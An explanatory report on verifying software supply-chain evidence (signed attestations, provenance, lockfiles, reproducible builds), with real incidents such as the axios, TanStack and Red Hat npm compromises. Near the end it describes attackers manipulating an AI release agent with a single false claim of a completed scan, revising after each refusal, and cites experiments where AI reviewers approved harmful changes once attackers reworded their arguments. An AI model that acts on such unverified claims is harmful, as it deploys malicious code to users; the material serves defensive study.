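### The billing image, step by step

The release agent's original request contained a ticket with three lines of plain text. A program following the procedure would fetch `billing:3.8`, compute the digest `c95b...` and look for three signed attestations. It would find none and stop at step 2, however convincing the ticket was.

Suppose the engineers then supply the signed records for the build, the scan and the approval. The provenance has a valid signature from the release pipeline and an entry in the log, so it passes steps 2 to 4. But its subject is `a41c...`, the image the pipeline built, and the program is checking `c95b...`, so the program stops at step 5. The engineers now know that the image in the registry isn't the one their pipeline produced, which no scan result or approval had shown.

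They move the tag back to the pipeline's image and try again. This time the program computes `a41c...`, and the provenance passes all the way to step 8. The scan report fails at step 5 because the security team had scanned an earlier attempt, `77e0...`. The approval fails at the same step because it contains no digest.

The security team scans `a41c...` and signs the result. The manager signs an approval of `a41c...`. All three attestations now pass, and the program issues a command to deploy `billing@sha256:a41c...`. If the attacker then moves the tag again, the servers will still fetch the right image, and they can recompute its digest as it arrives.

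### Which step stops which attack?

The same steps deal with most of the ways in which a false record can get an image deployed:

| Form | Variant | Stopped at | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsigned claim | | Step 2 | No signature to check |
| 2. Untrusted signer | The attacker's own key | Step 3 | The signer isn't in the trust root |
| | A trusted build service, but the attacker's repository | Step 7 | The source repository is wrong |
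| 3. True attestation of something else | An old scan beside a new image | Step 5 | The digests differ |
| | An old image with its own records | Step 8 | The release is no longer current |
| | Another package with its own verification summary | Step 7 | The resource address is wrong |
| 4. Missing attestation | | Step 2 | A required item is absent |
| 5. Artifact swapped after the check | | Step 9 | The servers ignore the moved tag |
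| 6. Compromised pipeline | | None | Everything matches |

Skipping a step allows the attack it prevents, even if the program performs all the others. Three of the attack variants have valid signatures and matching digests, and are stopped by the comparison with expectations and the freshness check.

The sixth form is different. Suppose an attacker has taken over the shop's release pipeline and makes it add the card-copying code during an official build. The result has the digest `d70e...`, and the scanner doesn't recognise the new code as harmful. The program then finds the following:

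| Step | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the digest | `d70e...` | Continue |
| 2. Signatures | All three attestations have valid ones | Pass |
| 3. Signers | The release pipeline, the security team and the manager | Pass |
| 4. Log | Entries exist, and the certificates were valid at the time | Pass |
| 5. Subject | `d70e...` in all three | Pass |
| 6. Predicate type | As expected | Pass |
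| 7. Expectations | The right builder, repository, workflow and branch, and a clean scan | Pass |
| 8. Freshness | The current release, with a scan from the same morning | Pass |
| 9. Deploy by digest | The servers fetch `d70e...` | The malicious image runs |

Raising the minimum level from L2 to L3 would make some versions of this attack harder, because an L3 platform has to stop one build from tampering with another. But the program takes the platform's level from the company's policy file. If an attacker breaks into a platform listed there as trusted up to L3, the program will keep treating its provenance as L3 until someone discovers the break-in and changes the file.

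## Do package managers and verification tools check the evidence?

The nine steps protect the billing service only if some program carries them out, and a release agent usually relies on existing tools for this. A package manager such as npm or pip downloads a package and its dependencies, and a separate command may verify an attestation. Many package managers install files without comparing them with any trusted value, and some verification commands have reported success when the required attestation was missing.

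### A malicious registry and 25 package managers

Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect a compromised registry. Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, ran each one in a container and sent its traffic through a proxy that could alter the registry's responses. The container trusted the proxy's certificate, so the proxy could act as a compromised registry. The proxy added malicious code to popular packages, and the attack succeeded if a sample project ran that code. The simulated attacker had no private signing keys, so checking signatures against the right key would have exposed the tampering.

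Many package managers keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency and often its digest. Ryan ran the tests with and without one:

| Did the package manager catch the altered package? | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Yes, always | Go, vcpkg |
| Yes, if the project had a lockfile | Bun, Bundler, Cargo, npm, pnpm, Poetry, SwiftPM, uv, Yarn |
| Only with a lockfile and extra steps | Conda, Gradle, Pip, NuGet, Pub |
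| No, or it has no lockfile | CocoaPods, Composer, Conan, cpanminus, Gem, Maven, PowerShellGet, PSResourceGet, R |

Fewer than half therefore had a lockfile that caught tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded.

A lockfile may contain digests that the package manager never uses to detect tampering, partly because lockfiles serve other purposes, such as giving every developer the same versions. Ryan also found package managers that used hashes insecurely, needed extra configuration to record or check them, or had no hashes.

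Even when a lockfile works, its digests can't show whether the locked files "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). When an agent updates a dependency, the package manager records the new version's digest even if that version is malicious.

Signatures could fill part of that gap, but only Go verified them by default. Six others, including npm and Maven, verified them after extra configuration. Nine, including pip, pnpm and uv, had missing or incomplete verification code, and the remaining nine had no signatures to verify. Ryan attributes the weaknesses to deliberate design choices, competing priorities and the difficulty of making verification convenient. An old signing scheme in RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, shows how little an optional check may achieve. The installer checks those signatures only if the user passes an option, and RubyGems'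 own guide describes the scheme as rarely used, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*.

The test shows what each tool does by default in one configuration, with popular packages and a simulated attack. It didn't include Linux distributions' installers. Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines and sign the results, so their installers accept only what the distribution built. On npm or PyPI, anyone with an account can upload a finished file. A registry's signature shows that the file matches the upload, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a legitimate one.

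### Settings that have no effect

A package manager may not run a check that a team has configured. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, installed a malicious dependency published 77 minutes earlier. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, explains that the project had set a seven-day cooldown, which should have made the package manager refuse any release less than a week old. But the project used a version of pnpm from before that setting existed, so pnpm ignored it and installed the package. The malware stole credentials, which contributed to a malicious release of the project's editor extension a week later.

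An agent that read the configuration file would have found a seven-day cooldown, and the installation would have finished normally even though the cooldown wasn't enforced. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error when they don't recognise a setting. That doesn't help a project that still runs an older version. Trying to install a package published an hour ago is a better test of a cooldown than reading the configuration.

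pnpm's default cooldown may also be weaker than its name suggests. Since version 11, pnpm has by default required releases to be at least one day old, but it allows a newer one if no older release fits the request. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, notes that since version 11.1.3, pnpm makes no such exception if the user sets the cooldown explicitly.

### Verification commands that wrongly reported success

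When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit status to the program that ran it. Zero means success, and any other number means failure. Deployment scripts often use this number alone to decide whether to continue, and an agent can easily do the same.

GitHub's command for verifying attestations, `gh attestation verify`, could return zero, the exit code for success, when an artifact had no attestation of the requested predicate type. The default type is SLSA provenance. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) explains that the error occurred only if the artifact had an attestation of some other type. For example, if the billing image had a scan attestation but no provenance, the command would still report success when checking for provenance.

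The flaw affected versions from 2.49.0 until GitHub fixed it in 2.67.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns that an attacker could use it to deploy malicious artifacts wherever the exit status controls deployment. OSV's *GHSA-fgw4-v983-mgp8* (2025) rates its severity as medium, at 6.3 out of 10.

Cosign had almost the same flaw three years earlier. In versions before 1.10.1, its `verify-attestation` command could accept an artifact that had no attestation of the requested type, as long as it had a validly signed one of another type. OSV's *False positive signature verification in cosign* names a public container image that reproduces the error. The image had an attestation about vulnerabilities but none containing an SPDX document, a standard list of a program's components. If a user had asked cosign to verify the SPDX attestation,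 it would have checked the signature on the other attestation and reported a pass.

In both cases, an agent could run the right command on the right image, report the result honestly and still be wrong. An engineer who tested the gate might also have missed the GitHub flaw, because the command correctly failed on images with no attestations. Revealing the flaw required an image with an attestation of the wrong type. A program that calls a verifier can protect itself by requesting the verified statements and checking that one has the required type and names the right digest.

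Package managers also have flaws that comparing digests would not prevent. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Threat Model, Revisited*, counted 126 security advisories for 23 package managers and registries between May and mid-September 2026. Much of that total came from three coordinated audits, so the count doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. The largest group, with 33 advisories, concerned path traversal, in which a hostile file path leads a program outside the folder it should use. In almost all of these, the path came from a field in the package's manifest, such as its name or version. The attacker fills in that field before publishing, so the package's digest can still match.

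### How many packages carry provenance?

A tool can verify provenance only if the publisher supplied it, and most don't. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems. Depending on the registry, 2.0% to 6.6% had an attestation or, on crates.io, a record of trusted publishing.

The share is much higher among actively maintained packages. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. On npm, 51.4% of the popular packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones had signed provenance. On RubyGems, only 5.9% of the sampled releases had a Sigstore signature, and on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, only 0.1% did.

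npm's provenance names the source repository, the commit and the build workflow. PyPI's usual attestation records which trusted publisher uploaded the file and gives less detail about the build. A gate that checks for SLSA build provenance would therefore find none for many PyPI packages that have an attestation. PyPI also lets publishers add attestations after the upload, so a program that finds none may need to check again later.

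Nobody appears to have counted how many users verify attestations. Ryan's results suggest few do, since most package managers don't check signatures unless someone configures them to. The agents in Shan's study didn't check provenance more often when they had to request approval before each command. They opened a provenance file before deciding whether to install in 3 of 960 trials with this step and in 6 of 960 without it. A script approved every request, so the study doesn't show what a careful human approver would have done.

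### The missing attestation in the axios attack

Because most packages have no attestation, a missing one is usually not suspicious. It is more suspicious when earlier releases of the same package had one.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. Version 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0. The attacker had only added a dependency, which installed remote-control malware. According to the maintainer's account, quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attacker had used a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting to trick the lead maintainer and gain access to his computer.

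Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) describes how the registry's public records showed a change between axios versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1. The first came from the project's pipeline through trusted publishing, but theMaintainer's account published the second directly, without a trusted publisher record. The email address on the account had also changed. VentureBeat adds that the malicious versions had no provenance and that no check rejected them for lacking it.

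An automatic check could have acted on this at once. VentureBeat reports that the first infections came 89 seconds after publication, while a commercial scanner took six minutes to flag the malware. npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours.

The other malicious version, 0.30.4, was harder to recognise. The maintainers still published the older 0.x versions with a long-lived token, and the genuine 0.30.3 had no provenance either. Someone who compared 0.30.4 only with 0.30.3 would have found the same account name and no difference except the email address.

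### Can a package manager act on the warning?

Since November 2025, pnpm has offered an optional policy that blocks a release if it has weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. The policy ranks a trusted publisher as the strongest evidence, followed by provenance, then no evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that enable it.

Santos-Grueiro tested the policy on 12 reconstructed incidents in which attackers published with stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including both axios versions. All 17 came from the five incidents in which the package already had provenance, an attestation or a trusted publisher. The policy missed the other releases because their packages had no earlier evidence to lose. In a larger census of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had any such evidence before the attack. The plausible range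 is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few large campaigns dominate the census.

The policy also blocks genuine releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones from installing. Fourteen of the 16 popular packages failed because of version 6.3.1 of semver, a library for comparing version numbers. In June 2023, semver's maintainers published a security fix for the 7.x line with provenance. A month later, one of them added the same fix to the older 6.x line by hand, without provenance, so pnpm rejects that version as a "possible package takeover".

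Comparing releases only within the same version line would allow semver 6.3.1, but it would also allow the malicious axios 0.30.4. A better remedy is for maintainers to publish fixes for old versions through the pipeline too. When pnpm blocked a fix that the maintainers of the uuid library had published by hand, they released it again through their trusted publisher five days after the first attempt, and pnpm accepted it. Until maintainers do this, users can exempt the one version they have reviewed. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempt whole packages instead, which also exempts any future malicious release.

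A stricter check on the signer produces even more false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that compares the full identity in each signing certificate with earlier ones. It raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases, mainly because the certificate also names the Git branch or tag, and many projects use a new tag for every release. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the figure to 13.9%, but would also hide a build from an unreviewed side branch. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow, accepting any tag, and still checking the branch for projects that publish from maintenance branches.

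Waiting to install new releases would have stopped more of the attacks than comparing evidence. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown 40. A cooldown only works if somebody finds the malware in the meantime, and it can delay urgent fixes. Several tools, including Dependabot and Renovate, now lift the cooldown when an advisory lists the delayed version as fixing a vulnerability. Comparing evidence is still useful against malicious releases that stay online longer than the cooldown, as five of the 17 flagged releases would have with a one-day wait.

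Attackers could also adapt to the policy, which checks what kind of evidence a release has but not whether that evidence comes from the right repository. Santos-Grueiro estimates that attackers with the same access could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the policy by adding evidence. For 13 of them, provenance from a repository the attacker controlled would have been enough. The axios attacker, who held the maintainer's account, could have replaced the trusted publisher. The repository check in step 7 would catch provenance from the wrong repository.

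The warning also depends on how the attacker publishes. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, and uploaded some malicious releases with a leaked token. Nesbitt notes that the lack of attestations on these releases helped investigators tell them apart. The attackers' earlier releases had gone through the project's own workflow and carried valid attestations, so a check for missing attestations would not have flagged them.

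## What if the provenance is genuine and the artifact is malicious?

The first malicious Ultralytics releases and the billing image `d70e...` had valid attestations because the official pipeline had built them. Two attacks in 2026 show how outsiders can use a genuine pipeline. At TanStack, attackers corrupted the build, although the source code was sound. At Red Hat, a working build service ran instructions that nobody had reviewed.

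### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), released the same day, traces the attack to 10 May, when the attacker copied the project's repository and prepared malicious code in the copy.

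On the morning of 11 May, the attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and an automated check ran the proposed code before any maintainer had approved it. The code left altered files in the build cache, which the release pipeline also used. At 11:31 the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, but the altered files stayed in the cache.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the cached files, and malware among them took the short-lived identity token that lets the pipeline publish and uploaded the malicious packages straight to npm. The pipeline's tests failed, so its own publishing step never ran. A second fix, accepted a minute after the first, started another run, which released the second version of each package.

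npm accepted the uploads because the token used to publish them came from the pipeline that the project had registered. The attacker didn't need to steal an npm password or a stored token, and according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), nobody had modified the publishing workflow.

The provenance was just as convincing. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the attestation of one malicious version. It accurately lists TanStack's repository, the release workflow, the `main` branch, a GitHub-hosted build machine and the address of the run. Kurmi, who works for the security company StepSecurity, adds that the malware could itself sign provenance using the pipeline's identity. He describes the result as SLSA Build Level 3, but a platform at that level puts signing out of reach of the build's own commands, and this one apparently did not.

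Only the address of the run could have raised suspicion. Anyone who opened it after the run ended would have seen that the run failed and skipped its publishing step, even though 42 packages had just appeared. TanStack suggests automatically checking for releases that come from an unexpected step, but this would not stop a more careful attacker. The project considers it lucky that the malware broke the tests, because otherwise the normal publishing step would have released the tampered packages.

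An outside researcher publicly reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload, though the postmortem's summary gives 20 minutes. StepSecurity's package scanner had also detected it. The maintainers, who had no alerts of their own, responded at about 20:00, established the full extent by 21:00 and found the cause by 21:30. They couldn't remove most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. They had to wait for npm to do it, and TanStack says this left the malware available for hours longer.

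The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It stole keys and passwords, then published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. It soon reached packages from UiPath and Mistral AI, among others. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

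### Red Hat, June 2026

On 1 June, attackers published 96 malicious versions of 32 npm packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. The packages are parts of the web interface for Red Hat's Hybrid Cloud Console. Together they had about 117,000 downloads a week, according to Makari (2026), in *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised to Spread a Credential-Stealing Worm*.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attackers had gained control of a GitHub account with permission to change the code. How they did so is unknown. In *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the most detailed reconstruction, Proulx (2026) suspects that they stole the credentials from a developer's computer.

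The `main` branch was protected, so changes to it needed a reviewed pull request. Instead of changing it, the attackers created temporary branches and put their own version of the release workflow in each one, under the original filename. npm accepted packages published from these branches because its trusted publishing checks the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the project has set one, a named environment, but not the branch. The nine branches that Proulx recovered had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

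SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) has a table comparing the attestation of one malicious version with that of the clean version before it. The table also includes the TanStack attestation that Kurmi published.

| Field | Red Hat `patch-client` 4.0.3 (clean) | Red Hat `patch-client` 4.0.4 (malicious) | TanStack `router-generator` 1.166.48 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | `RedHatInsights/javascript-clients` | `RedHatInsights/javascript-clients` | `TanStack/router` |
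| Workflow | `ci.yml` | `ci.yml` | `release.yml` |
| Branch | `main` | `oidc-4d5900f3` | `main` |

A policy that requires `refs/heads/main`, like the one for the billing service, would have rejected the malicious Red Hat package at step 7 but accepted the TanStack package. The npm command for auditing signatures reported the malicious Red Hat versions as verified because it doesn't check the branch.

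The first malicious versions appeared at 10:53 UTC, and two more waves followed at about 13:45 and 14:23. Outside companies noticed them, and StepSecurity filed reports in all three affected repositories. Proulx mentions a detailed public analysis completed by about 15:00. Red Hat removed most of the infected packages within two hours of publication, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026).

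Removing packages did not end the attack. When SafeDep wrote its analysis, the newest version of every affected package was still one from the third wave, so upgrading to escape the malware would have installed it. Proulx found that the stolen account was still active at 20:24, nine and a half hours after the first upload. npm later removed the remaining versions and, according to Microsoft (2026), added protections against unauthorised publishing under Red Hat's name. Red Hat said that it had released no version of the console during the attack and that customers didn't need to act.

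Late in the day, the attackers also planted files on other branches of the source code. These ran malware when a developer opened the project in a common editor or started a coding agent in it. An AI agent that fetched one of those branches to inspect the source could have been infected even if npm had already removed the malicious packages.

### Three later cases

On 28 August, attackers compromised OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for use with one of TanStack's libraries. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance. Aikido's *Popular code generator for TanStack Query hit by supply chain worm* describes how the malware again stole credentials and spread to the victim's other packages. Unlike the earlier attacks, this one started from a single package,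 but Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that it could spread to the npm, RubyGems and PyPI registries.

In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a compromised npm package (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). That package also had valid provenance because the attackers abused trusted publishing.

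The October case involved a flaw in npm's trusted publishing rather than a break-in at one project. Trusted publishing controls who may publish a package, so a weakness in it can put many projects at risk at once. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, with 10 million downloads. These figures count exposed packages, not successful attacks.

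### What genuine provenance leaves open

Provenance records the source and the builder, but it doesn't establish that the source was fit to release or that nobody had interfered with the builder. TanStack's attestation correctly identified a branch with legitimate code, but malware was running inside the build. Red Hat's attestation correctly identified the attackers' temporary branch, and GitHub's build service ran that branch's workflow as written.

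Even so, provenance made the investigations faster. SafeDep says the attestation explains the Red Hat compromise, because it records the repository, workflow, commit and trigger behind each malicious release. Investigators could see from the branch name how the attackers had published. Without provenance, they would first have had to find out whether someone had stolen an npm token, taken over the pipeline or uploaded the files from a maintainer's computer. The record also remained after npm deleted the malicious packages, so Proulx could still find the temporary branch and its commit in Sigstore's transparency log.

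Nobody appears to have measured how much time this saved, and the attestations couldn't show how the attackers had obtained the GitHub account. The benefit also comes only after the malware has run on somebody's machine. Provenance doesn't establish whether the source and the build can be trusted, so a release agent needs evidence about both before deployment.

### Rebuilding the artifact

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same bytes. A second party can then rebuild the artifact and compare digests. Many ordinary builds fail this test without any tampering, because the tools record the current time, the order in which they read files or the names of folders on the build machine. The team has to remove such differences and pin the version of every tool before a mismatch can suggest tampering.

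For the billing service, the shop could run a second builder with its own machine, credentials and cache. The gate would require build attestations from both builders for the same digest. Suppose the compromised pipeline produces `d70e...` and the second builder produces `6b3f...` from the same commit. The mismatch wouldn't show which build is wrong, but the gate would block the deployment anyway.

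An independent rebuild would very probably have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because the source code was clean and a builder with a fresh cache would not have loaded the attacker's files. The difference between the clean and malicious versions was also large enough to find without an exact rebuild. In Kurmi's comparison, the clean version of one package had 101 files and was 0.9 megabytes, while the malicious one had 124 files and was 3.2 megabytes. The added files included one that the package's manifest didn't list for publication. A rough comparison like this takes little effort, but an attacker could evade it by hiding a smaller change in an existing file.

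For Red Hat, a second builder using the project's usual build commands would have produced a different package and revealed the attack. But the attestation named the attackers' workflow, and a builder who reran that workflow would have run their malware. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code in the source itself, or in a dependency that both builders download, because the digests will match.

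Most of the effort goes into making builds reproducible and keeping them that way. After that, every release needs a second build. A company is unlikely to rebuild thousands of outside dependencies itself, but it could accept signed results from an organisation that rebuilds popular packages, provided that organisation doesn't share machines or credentials with the publisher.

### Attested source review

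A source-review attestation is a signed statement that certain people reviewed a particular commit and that it reached a protected branch. SLSA's Source Track covers such evidence. A gate could read the commit from the provenance and require such an attestation for that commit.

Requiring source review would have stopped the Red Hat packages, since nobody had reviewed the commits on the temporary branches. It would not have stopped TanStack's, because the commits named there were real fixes that a maintainer had accepted. Rebuilding is most useful in cases like TanStack's, where source review helps least, so a company worried about both kinds of attack needs evidence from both review and rebuilding.

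Review takes people's time, and many open-source projects have only one maintainer. Proulx points out that such a project has no second reviewer, and that anyone who steals the maintainer's credentials can change `main` directly. Review can also fail. In experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues, AI reviewers approved almost every harmful change once the attacker had revised the argument for it. The attestation should therefore record who or what reviewed the change, so that a company can decide whether an AI reviewer's approval is enough.

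Red Hat could have blocked the attackers' route more easily. GitHub lets a project define an environment that only chosen branches can use, and npm can require a release to come from that environment. Proulx recommends this setting as the only one that ties publication to a trusted branch. He inferred from the attack that Red Hat had not used it. Users can't impose the setting on someone else's project, but they can compare the branch in the provenance with the one the project normally releases from.

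### Human approval before release

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing. The pipeline uploads a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer passes a two-factor check and approves it (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). An attacker who controls the pipeline must then also obtain the maintainer's second factor or trick the maintainer into approving the package.

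Proulx concludes that this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. It would probably have stopped TanStack's too, because a maintainer would have found 84 unexpected packages in the queue after two failed runs. TanStack's postmortem lists the lack of review for each release as a weakness of trusted publishing.

Approval is much weaker when the maintainer is expecting a release. If the TanStack malware had not broken the tests, the tampered packages would have arrived in the queue as part of a normal release, and a maintainer might well have approved them. The same applies to `d70e...`, which came from an official build. To catch it, the maintainer needs something to compare it against, such as the digest from an independent rebuild or a list of files changed since the last version.

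Somebody has to be available to approve every release, and maintainers who publish several times a day may start approving without looking. The option also loses its value if an organisation gives the second factor to the release agent, because anyone who misleads the agent then gets both approvals. The project also has to remove any older token that can publish without a second factor. Kurmi found that the TanStack malware searched for such tokens.

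### Waiting before installing

A one-day wait would have protected users from both attacks, as long as they acted on the warnings. Researchers reported the TanStack packages publicly after half an hour and the Red Hat packages within about four hours.

Waiting to install a package can help even if nobody else installs it first. In these two attacks, security companies found the malware by examining new uploads. That kind of detection still depends on the malware showing detectable signs. TanStack's attacker reused a published attack tool and broke the tests, and the project thinks a more careful attacker could have stayed hidden for hours longer. Malware that does nothing for a week could outlast a three-day wait.

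Developers disagree about whether to rely on delays. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises an online discussion in which one participant called a waiting period the lowest-tech solution available. Another replied that a delay still works when attackers change how they disguise their code, and gives scanners time to work. Several participants wanted package authors to sign releases with their own keys, as Linux distributions do. One answered that distributions are safer because few people can publish and releases take time, and that a compromised build system will sign malware too.

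A signing key kept on the author's separate device would have helped against the TanStack attack, which did not involve a maintainer's computer. It might not have helped Red Hat, if Proulx is right that the attackers had access to a developer's machine. In either case, users would have had to check the signature.

Waiting delays urgent fixes, and it doesn't make the billing service's own image any safer, because that image is in a private registry where no outside company will examine it.

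### Watching the logs

TanStack learned of the attack from outsiders, although the evidence was public from the first minute. A project can run a program that watches the registry and the transparency log for new entries under its own name and compares them with the releases it planned. Such a program would have found dozens of TanStack releases with no corresponding successful workflow run, and Red Hat releases from an unknown branch. Proulx also recommends watching for branches that appear and disappear within minutes, which GitHub records separately.

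Monitoring is cheap to run, but someone has to answer the alerts at any hour, and people will start ignoring them if too many are false. It also can't prevent the first infections, which began within two minutes in the axios attack. Even with an alert at 19:20, TanStack would have had to wait for npm to remove most of the packages. Alerts help more when users wait before installing, because the project then has time to warn them.

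A malicious release that coincides with a planned one will not stand out in the log. The entry for `d70e...` would have looked like any other release of the billing service.

### Testing what a package does

Rebuilding, review and approval all concern how an artifact was produced. Another approach is to run it somewhere safe and see what it does. Kurmi did this with an infected package from the OpenSearch project. During installation it made four network connections. Two went to npm, as expected, and the malware made the other two.

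Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, automate such a test for Python packages and fit it to the program that will use them. It works as follows:

1. Preflight reads the program and lists the functions it uses from each package.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, writes a short test that calls those functions. Fixed rules accept the test or send it back for one revision.
3. Preflight installs the package and runs the test in a restricted container, recording network connections, reads of sensitive settings, changes to files and new processes.
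4. It does the same with an earlier version of the package and looks for behaviour that is new.
5. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One critical finding makes the package suspicious, and two or more make it malicious.
6. Preflight signs the verdict as an attestation, tied to the program and to the exact versions of its dependencies. A separate checker lets the program run only if the verdict is clean.

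The comparison in step 4 is a set difference:

```
Δ_A(P_v, P_b) = F(P_v, A) \ F(P_b, A)
```

F(P_v, A) is the set of behaviours that Preflight observes when it uses version v of package P in the way program A does. F(P_b, A) is the corresponding set for the earlier version b. The difference contains the behaviours observed only in the new version. Many harmless packages make network connections, so a new connection is stronger evidence of malicious code than the fact that a package makes connections at all.

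Jandali and colleagues tested four packages from real attacks, one of them in two different uses:

| Package | How the program used it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | As a client for AI models | Clean |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | As a proxy server | Malicious |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | To create a model | Malicious |
| ctx 0.2.2 | To create the package's main object | Malicious |
| DurableTask | No earlier version for comparison | Malicious |

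In a separate test, all 100 harmless packages received a clean verdict. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Writing the tests for the five cases cost about $0.03 in model fees, excluding the cost of running the containers.

Preflight found nothing wrong with Ultralytics or ctx when it only imported them, but it detected both when it called the functions that the program needed. Checking that a package installs and loads normally is therefore a poor test, and a release agent could easily settle for it.

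The clean verdict for LiteLLM is correct only for the client program that was tested. The package contained malware, but that program never reached it. The researchers had planned only the client test and added the proxy test to exercise the affected code. If the client program changes, its attestation stops matching and Preflight has to test again. But Preflight can miss code that a program loads through a plugin or chooses while running. An agent that read "LiteLLM: clean" and reused the verdict for another program would be relying on a test that didn't cover that program.

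The malicious verdict on DurableTask is weaker than it looks, because it was based on three network addresses and two of them belonged to the test environment. Without those two, there would have been one critical finding, and Preflight's rules would have rated the package suspicious instead of malicious, though the checker would still have blocked it.

Preflight handles only Python, so the study provides little evidence about the TanStack and Red Hat malware. A similar tool for npm would have had a good chance of catching both, since they ran during installation and contacted outside servers. But the Red Hat malware checked its environment first. Microsoft found that it stopped on machines with certain language settings and could limit itself to build pipelines, and SafeDep found further settings that kept parts of it inactive. Malware that detects a test environment can avoid doing harm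 until it reaches the real one. Four incidents are too few to show how often such evasion would defeat Preflight.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub owns npm and runs the build service that both attacks abused. In July 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) summarised the changes GitHub had made since March. InfoQ's account lets us compare those changes with the year's attacks.

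Two changes address TanStack's weaknesses. Workflow runs triggered by untrusted outsiders can no longer write to the shared build cache, and workflows no longer fetch outsiders' code in commonly exploited situations unless the project allows it. According to TanStack, the attack needed every step to work, so either change could have stopped it.

Version 12 of npm also stops packages from running scripts during installation, unless the user permits it, and blocks dependencies fetched directly from a repository or web address. These defaults would have kept the TanStack and Red Hat malware from starting during installation, as both did, but they don't stop malware that runs only when the program calls a function, as in Ultralytics and ctx. Some legitimate packages need installation scripts, and InfoQ expects the change to break builds whose owners never checked for such packages.

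Other changes add delays. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days before it proposes a new version. npm also blocks publishing from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This block covers cases like the axios attack, in which the account's email address had changed, but it would not have affected TanStack or Red Hat, whose attackers published through the pipeline.

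InfoQ notes that the moderate changes apply automatically, but projects have to opt in to the strongest protections, staged and trusted publishing. Its list of changes doesn't include a branch check for trusted publishing, so a project that hasn't restricted its releases to a protected branch may still be open to the method that worked against Red Hat, and its users would have to notice the branch name themselves.

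## Should the agent or a separate gate decide on deployment?

Checking the branch name in the provenance protects the online shop only if a wrong name stops the deployment. The shop could let the release agent read the evidence and decide, or have the agent run a verification program and act on the result. It could also put a gate that the agent can't change or bypass between the agent and the production servers.

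### What can a false record still achieve?

If the agent decides alone, an attacker only has to convince the agent. One typed line claiming that a scan was completed may be enough, and each refusal gives the attacker a chance to revise the claim, as in the attacks on AI code reviewers.

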